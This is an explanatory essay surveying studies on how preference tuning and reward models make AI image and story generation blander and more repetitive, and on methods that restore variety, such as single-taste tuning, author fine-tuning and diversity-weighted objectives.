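For images, Guo and colleagues tested whether tuned models can make something unattractive on request. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for features that raters usually mark down, such as dim lighting, clashing colors or an oppressive mood. Each image generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered version. Guo and colleagues then checked which picture reward models scored higher for the altered caption. Another AI model judged which picture fit the altered caption better, and its judgments closely matched those of human raters.

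In one case, the caption specified poor lighting and a missing background. HPSv3, the reward model trained only on pairs that annotators agreed about, scored the conventional picture 11.56 and the requested one 0.17. Across all pairs, it chose the right picture 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

CLIP and BLIP, two older models that learned to match images with text but had no training on preferences, chose correctly 91% and 97% of the time. Developers built several reward models on top of them, so we can compare scores before and after preference training. ImageReward, which started from BLIP, scored 76%, while the CLIP-based PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored 85% and 57%. Preference training made all three worse at the task, though PickScore only slightly. HPSv3 did worst, but it isn't among the reward models that Guo and colleagues trace to CLIP or BLIP, so it has no earlier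 score for comparison.

### Happy faces

Guo and colleagues also generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. They then asked the models to choose the picture that matched a negative emotion:

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward (built on BLIP) | 55% | 49% | 77% |
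| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026) reports that HPSv3 picked the happy face 81% of the time when the caption asked for anger. In an example on the paper's conference poster, the happy version scored 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6.

The test has a flaw, because the happy picture was always the original and the others were edits of it. If editing left small defects, a reward model sensitive to image quality would favor the original whatever its expression. Guo and colleagues could check this by starting from angry faces and editing them to look happy.

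Their test of image generators avoids the problem. They wrote 30 neutral descriptions with a gap for the emotion and gave them to FLUX.1 Dev and to DanceFlux, a version tuned further on the scores of HPSv2.1 and CLIP. BLIP then rated how well each face showed the requested emotion:

| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

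The extra tuning made the generator better at happy faces and worse at all the others. This is good evidence that training on a reward model for general taste can make images blander, even when a user asks for the opposite. FLUX.1 Dev had probably already received some aesthetic tuning, so the comparison may understate the total effect.

DanceFlux did badly on the altered captions too. About 64% of the time, its picture for the altered caption fit that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. Guo and colleagues compared two other tuned generators with their starting models. Playground 2.5 also followed the captions less often than its starting model, while a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore showed no significant change.

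### *The Scream* scores 5.23

In Guo and colleagues' examples, HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while typical AI images made to look attractive score around 10 to 15. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a gap of five points would mean that raters choose the AI image more than 99% of the time.

The problem extends beyond a few famous paintings. About 10,000 artworks averaged 5.86, which would place them tenth out of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. BLIP reliably matched the same artworks with their captions, so they weren't too strange for a small model to interpret. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs that deliberately use blur, grain or harsh exposure. For each one, they generated a clean image of the same subject without that style. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher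 on average, even though the caption specified the photograph's style.

These experiments show that a reward model can give unusual work lower scores, and that a generator trained on those scores can become worse at producing such work. They don't show that averaging different people's tastes is the cause, since nearly all raters may prefer smiling faces and polished pictures.

Individual viewers' ratings would help here, as they would for the lighthouse stories, but Guo and colleagues didn't collect any. If many people loved *The Scream* and many others hated it, its low score would fit the averaging explanation. If most people rated the painting highly, HPSv3 would be wrong about what people like.

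## What happens to creative output when the training target is changed

Another way to test the explanations is to change how a model is trained and see what it then makes. A developer can change whose judgments the reward model learns from, or which texts and pictures the generator copies before that. The explanations predict different results:

| If the main cause is | One reader's judgments replace pooled ones | New examples to copy, same judgments |
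|---|---|---|
| Averaging | More character, which some other readers dislike | Little lasting change |
| A shared liking for the familiar | Little change | Little lasting change |
| Steep optimization | A different favorite, repeated just as often | Perhaps a different favorite, repeated just as often |
| Narrow examples | Little change | A large change |

If averaging or familiarity is the cause, the changes in the last column wouldn't last because tuning on the same judgments would reverse them. A developer could also keep the same readers and examples but reward variety directly. That should help a lot if optimization is the cause, whoever the readers are. If averaging is the cause, the model may write more kinds of story, but polarizing ones will still score badly.

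Training on a single group's taste should make the work livelier, but it could also make it more repetitive. In the three-story example with β at 0.25, the ideal model trained on both groups' average ratings writes the melancholic story over 96% of the time. If the developer trains on the first group's ratings alone, the model writes the surreal story 99.97% of the time, because the gap between the top two stories is wider for that group (9 to 7) than for the average (7 to 6).

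### Krea's own taste

Krea acted on its belief that pooled taste satisfies nobody. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a vendor's summary of Krea's technical report, describes how. Krea started from flux-dev-raw, an early version of FLUX without the usual aesthetic tuning, and fine-tuned it on hand-picked images that met its own standards and synthetic images from an earlier model, Krea-1. It then ran preference optimization, often for several rounds, on judgments that followed one artistic direction, made by annotators who knew the model's weaknesses well. Krea found that fewer than a million examples were enough for good results.

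Black Forest Labs says FLUX.1 Krea did better than earlier open image models in human preference assessments and about as well as the company's closed model FLUX1.1 Pro. In its announcement, the company gives no figures and doesn't identify the judges.

If the claim is right, it is a slight problem for the averaging explanation. A model tuned to one taste should be less popular overall than models tuned to everyone's, for the same reason that the melancholic story beats the surreal one. If it is more popular, the earlier models probably weren't making the best compromise between tastes. Weak scoring models could be the reason. LoraAI notes that many of them shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and a model can hardly penalize waxy skin from such a small copy.

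Guo and colleagues tested whether image generators, including FLUX.1 Krea, produce unattractive images on request. The table shows how far the HPSv3 score fell when the caption asked for unattractive features, and how well the image matched that caption, as measured by BLIP. A large fall is good because HPSv3 gives lower scores to images with those features.

| Generator | Extra tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score | BLIP match |
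|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None beyond the release version | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| DanceFlux | General taste and prompt match | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's taste | 4.4 | 0.95 |

FLUX.1 Krea also generated angrier and sadder faces on request than FLUX.1 Dev, scoring 0.65 against 0.51 for anger and 0.55 against 0.48 for sadness, though it did slightly worse on fear.

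These results fit the prediction that a coherent taste restores character. But Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, that Krea started from a rawer model and tuned it lightly. PrefFlux's developers also used reinforcement learning, but aimed it at following instructions, and the model still made ugly pictures nearly as readily as FLUX.1 Dev. So optimization doesn't make images pretty unless the reward favors prettiness.

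To isolate the effect of the raters' taste, Krea would have to tune flux-dev-raw again with the same images and the same number of judgments, but from people with mixed tastes. According to LoraAI, Krea did try existing public preference datasets and got some unexpected behaviors. Those datasets probably differ from Krea's in more than the range of tastes, since Krea's annotators were unusually familiar with the model. Krea's Sangwu Lee also said on Hacker News that the team had distilled Krea-1 into the FLUX.1 Dev architecture, so the model may have inherited some of its look from Krea-1's pictures rather than from the raters' judgments.

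### A safe house style returns

Krea ran into a house style again while building Krea 2, its 2026 model. Users tend to type short prompts, but Krea had trained the image model on long captions, so it trained a language model to add visual detail to each prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, Krea trained this prompt expander with reinforcement learning. The reward combined scores for the resulting pictures with checks that the longer prompt still matched the request.

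Lee and colleagues report that prompt expanders can learn "a single safe, high-reward house style", especially when the image scores dominate. To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences among the pictures in a group. They briefly tried phasing it out during training, but the expander quickly went back to less varied pictures once the reward's weight became too small, so they kept it on throughout.

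They give no measurements, but the optimization explanation predicts this pattern. To tune its image model, Krea had collected judgments in house from people familiar with the model's quirks. If the expander's image scores reflected the same judgments, the house style appeared without a large crowd of raters whose tastes could cancel out.

Optimization alone doesn't explain why the house style was safe. In a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Lee argues that the large labs narrowed their image models to make them reliable, because the most dependable way to draw a person is to put an average-looking one in the middle of the frame. For the prompt "burning skull", his slide shows four similar orange skulls from ChatGPT and four quite different ones from Krea 2. The argument is plausible, though a competitor's slide with four pictures from each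 model only illustrates it and doesn't test it.

Training on even a single viewer's ratings could make a model cautious, at least until it learned to make daring pictures reliably. Suppose the viewer rates a daring composition 9 when it works and 3 when it doesn't, and the model gets it right half the time. The daring composition averages 6, so a centered portrait that always gets a 7 wins. The arithmetic is the same as with two groups of readers, except that the ratings vary between attempts instead of between people.

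### One author's voice

Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". They tested whether training ChatGPT on a single author's books would replace that voice. They prompted three models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, and also fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of those authors.

Experts and general readers then compared these models' passages with human imitations, blind as before, and chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. Together with the comparisons of prompted models, this produced 10,920 judgments. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, with the odds ratio in parentheses:

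| Readers and question | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on one author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Experts, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The result held for almost all the authors. For quality, 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their comparisons, and the median model won 67%. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages as AI writing, down from 97%. Clichés and similar features no longer explained a significant part of the experts' choices. Having more of an author's text to train on didn't noticeably improve the imitation. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81.

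This effect is large, but the experiment changed the training examples rather than the raters, since fine-tuning on an author's books uses no ratings. The ChatGPT model had already gone through OpenAI's preference tuning, and fine-tuning on a few books still changed how it wrote, so the earlier training hadn't destroyed its ability to write differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't then tune the fine-tuned models on pooled judgments. If they had, the bland voice might have come back, as the averaging explanation predicts.

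The general readers' choices are harder to reconcile with that explanation because they, like the experts, chose the AI passages more often. If ChatGPT's usual voice were the best available compromise, a more distinctive voice should have put off more readers than it pleased, but it was apparently more popular.

These results call for some caution. The authors were all acclaimed, so their styles had already appealed to many people. The prompted passages came from three models but the fine-tuned ones came only from ChatGPT, and readers compared both kinds with human writing rather than with each other. General readers still agreed very little about quality, at 0.12 on the scale where 0 is chance, up from 0.08. A forced choice also doesn't record whether readers who chose the human passage merely preferred it or hated the AI one.

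*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) also restored some character without changing the raters. The researchers taught tuned models to mark certain spans of a text as creative and to write those spans more like a base model would. Annotators found the results more creative than the ordinary tuned models' writing in 70.3% of cases.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

If repetition comes from the training objective, a developer should be able to reduce it without finding new readers. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried this with stories from r/WritingPrompts. Upvotes from many readers still decided which story in each pair was better, but training gave more weight to pairs in which the better story was unusual.

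Their method modifies direct preference optimization. For a pair with a preferred story w and a rejected story l, the loss becomes

−δ(w) · log σ(β log[q(w)/p(w)] − β log[q(l)/p(l)])

The function σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Everything after δ(w) is the ordinary loss, which falls when the tuned model q raises the probability of w, relative to the reference model p, more than it raises that of l. The new factor δ(w) measures how far the preferred story w is, on average, from the other stories for the same prompt. This distance can reflect meaning, style or both.

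Suppose a prompt has four stories whose average distances from the rest are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Chung and colleagues subtract the smallest distance from each and rescale the results so that they add up to the number of stories, which gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair won by the most typical story then has no effect on training, and a pair won by the most unusual one counts four times as much as a pair won by either of the other two. Each pair takes the weight of its winning story, so an unusual story doesn't add weight to the pairs it loses.

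"Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing" tested a training loss that gives more weight to stories unlike the others written for the same prompt. It trained two small models, from the Llama and Mistral families, and had each write four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. Another model, trained to predict upvotes, scored the quality. Several well-known models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored high on quality but low on variety, while the human stories scored lower on quality but varied much more. The best model trained with the new loss, a Llama model, came close to GPT-4o's quality and the human stories' variety in meaning, with slightly less variety in style.

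One prompt asked for a story about a frightened new king, literal or metaphorical. All four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone who has just gained power, or is about to, and doubts themselves. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life and about a young bear prince with an arranged marriage. It also wrote about a child who meets spirits while diving, a story that seems to have little to do with the prompt.

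Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four summarized stories without knowing which model had written them:

| New loss compared with | More diverse set | Set with the best story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| Ordinary preference optimization | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The remaining answers were "hard to decide", and quality didn't differ by a statistically significant amount from ordinary preference optimization. Researchers who judge their own method may recognize its stories even in a blind test, especially next to GPT-4o's.

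The comparison with ordinary preference optimization is more useful because both methods used the same starting model, stories and upvotes. It shows that changing the objective can increase variety even when readers' judgments are still pooled. Even with the ordinary loss, the trained models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, and Chung and colleagues suggest this was because the training data included varied human responses to each prompt. They didn't measure whether more readers loved or hated the results, so the experiment is better evidence about repetition than about blandness.

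The method worked less well with only four stories per prompt, possibly in part because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, select pairs instead of weighting them, using rare, good responses as winners and common, poor ones as losers. They report a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates. In Chung and colleagues' tests, this method produced less variety than their own.

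### Forty shades of blue

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) separated the effects of rewarding quality and variety more directly. The researchers had one model answer each request in six numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3". An answer earned a bonus for being very different from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score, given by an ordinary reward model, passed a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request.

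When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the original Qwen3-8B model named about 18 different shades, while the trained model named 40. The trained model's answers were 77% more diverse than those of the original model with the same role instructions, so the roles alone don't explain the difference. When training rewarded only quality, the answers were less diverse than with the roles alone. When it rewarded only diversity, the model's accuracy on general tests collapsed if it was using the roles.

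This is good evidence that optimizing for quality can narrow the output and that adding variety to the objective can reverse the narrowing, even without changing the reward model. The evidence on creative quality is less clear. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers, diversity rose from 0.22 to 0.47 and the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. These scores are automated, and a request such as naming a shade of blue doesn't test storytelling. Readers' ratings of stories would show whether the extra variety includes anything people love.

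### Copying a population

A developer could also train a model to write each kind of story as often as people do, instead of aiming for the best work. If a fifth of writers produce surreal stories, a perfectly trained model would produce them a fifth of the time, however many readers dislike them.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied whether plain supervised fine-tuning can achieve this. They measured repetition by the collision probability C, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. With ten equally common answers, C is 0.1. They proved that

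|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

The KL divergence here averages over people's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model that never gives an answer people do give. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability C can differ from people's by at most 0.1. If people give ten equally common answers, their C is 0.1, so the model's is at most 0.2, which is equivalent to at least five equally common answers.

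They tested this by fine-tuning four small models on responses to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After roughly 3,000 examples, every model's typical repetition rate was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Training on too few examples could increase repetition. The model that started closest to the human rate at one point repeated answers 2.2 times as often as people on one survey, before more examples brought the rate back down.

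Computer programs showed a similar pattern. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

These results support the idea that Olmo 3 lost so much variety in supervised fine-tuning because its examples were narrow, not because fine-tuning has to narrow a model. If so, developers could get more varied stories by training on more varied examples.

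Skobelev and colleagues didn't test fiction, where two stories almost never match word for word and far more examples might be needed. Chung and colleagues' results hint at what would happen. After ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit stories, their models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, but less varied ones than people. These models, which learned to copy weak writers as well as strong ones, also had the lowest predicted ratings in the study.

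### Changing only the readers

To isolate the effect of averaging, researchers would have to vary only whose judgments they use. They could start with one base model and one set of story pairs, then collect equal numbers of judgments from three sources: a pool of readers with mixed tastes, several individual readers, and groups of readers with similar tastes. They would train a reward model on each set of judgments and use it to tune a copy of the base model.

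Groups of raters with similar tastes are necessary because one person's judgments differ from a crowd's in more than taste. A single reader is probably more consistent, which widens the gaps between scores and makes the tuning more aggressive. A group with similar tastes still contains many people, so it helps separate the effect of the number of raters from the effect of the range of their tastes. The tuned models should also end up equally far from the base model in KL divergence, because if they shared the same β, the ones with wider score gaps would move further.

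Collecting all the comparisons from a single reader is slow but possible. At two minutes per pair, 10,000 comparisons would take one person about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers put prices on chatbot responses, and the labelers averaged more than 5,000 judgments each.

Readers who supplied none of the training data would then rate how much they liked each story and say whether they wanted to stop reading and how familiar it seemed. If averaging is the main cause, a model tuned to one taste should get more 9s from readers who share it and more 2s from those who don't, while the pooled model gets mostly 6s and 7s. If all the models' stories seem equally familiar and get similar ratings, the main cause is more likely to be a shared liking for the familiar. If each model has a distinct character but keeps producing the same story, optimization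 is probably causing the repetition.

The judges should be people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that AI judges strongly favored the output of reasoning models. When human raters agree no more than chance would predict, the paper calls the majority vote a "fragile artifact" of who happened to be in the sample and recommends identifying types of raters instead.

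Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Li and colleagues followed one base model through each stage of training with the same story openings, but didn't vary the raters. Krea tuned a model to one coherent taste, but didn't tune a matching model to mixed tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues had separate groups of experts and general readers judge the output blind, but changed the training text rather than the judgments. Chung and colleagues held the judgments fixed and changed the objective. The lay and expert clusters that Marco and colleagues found would be natural groups to train on first.
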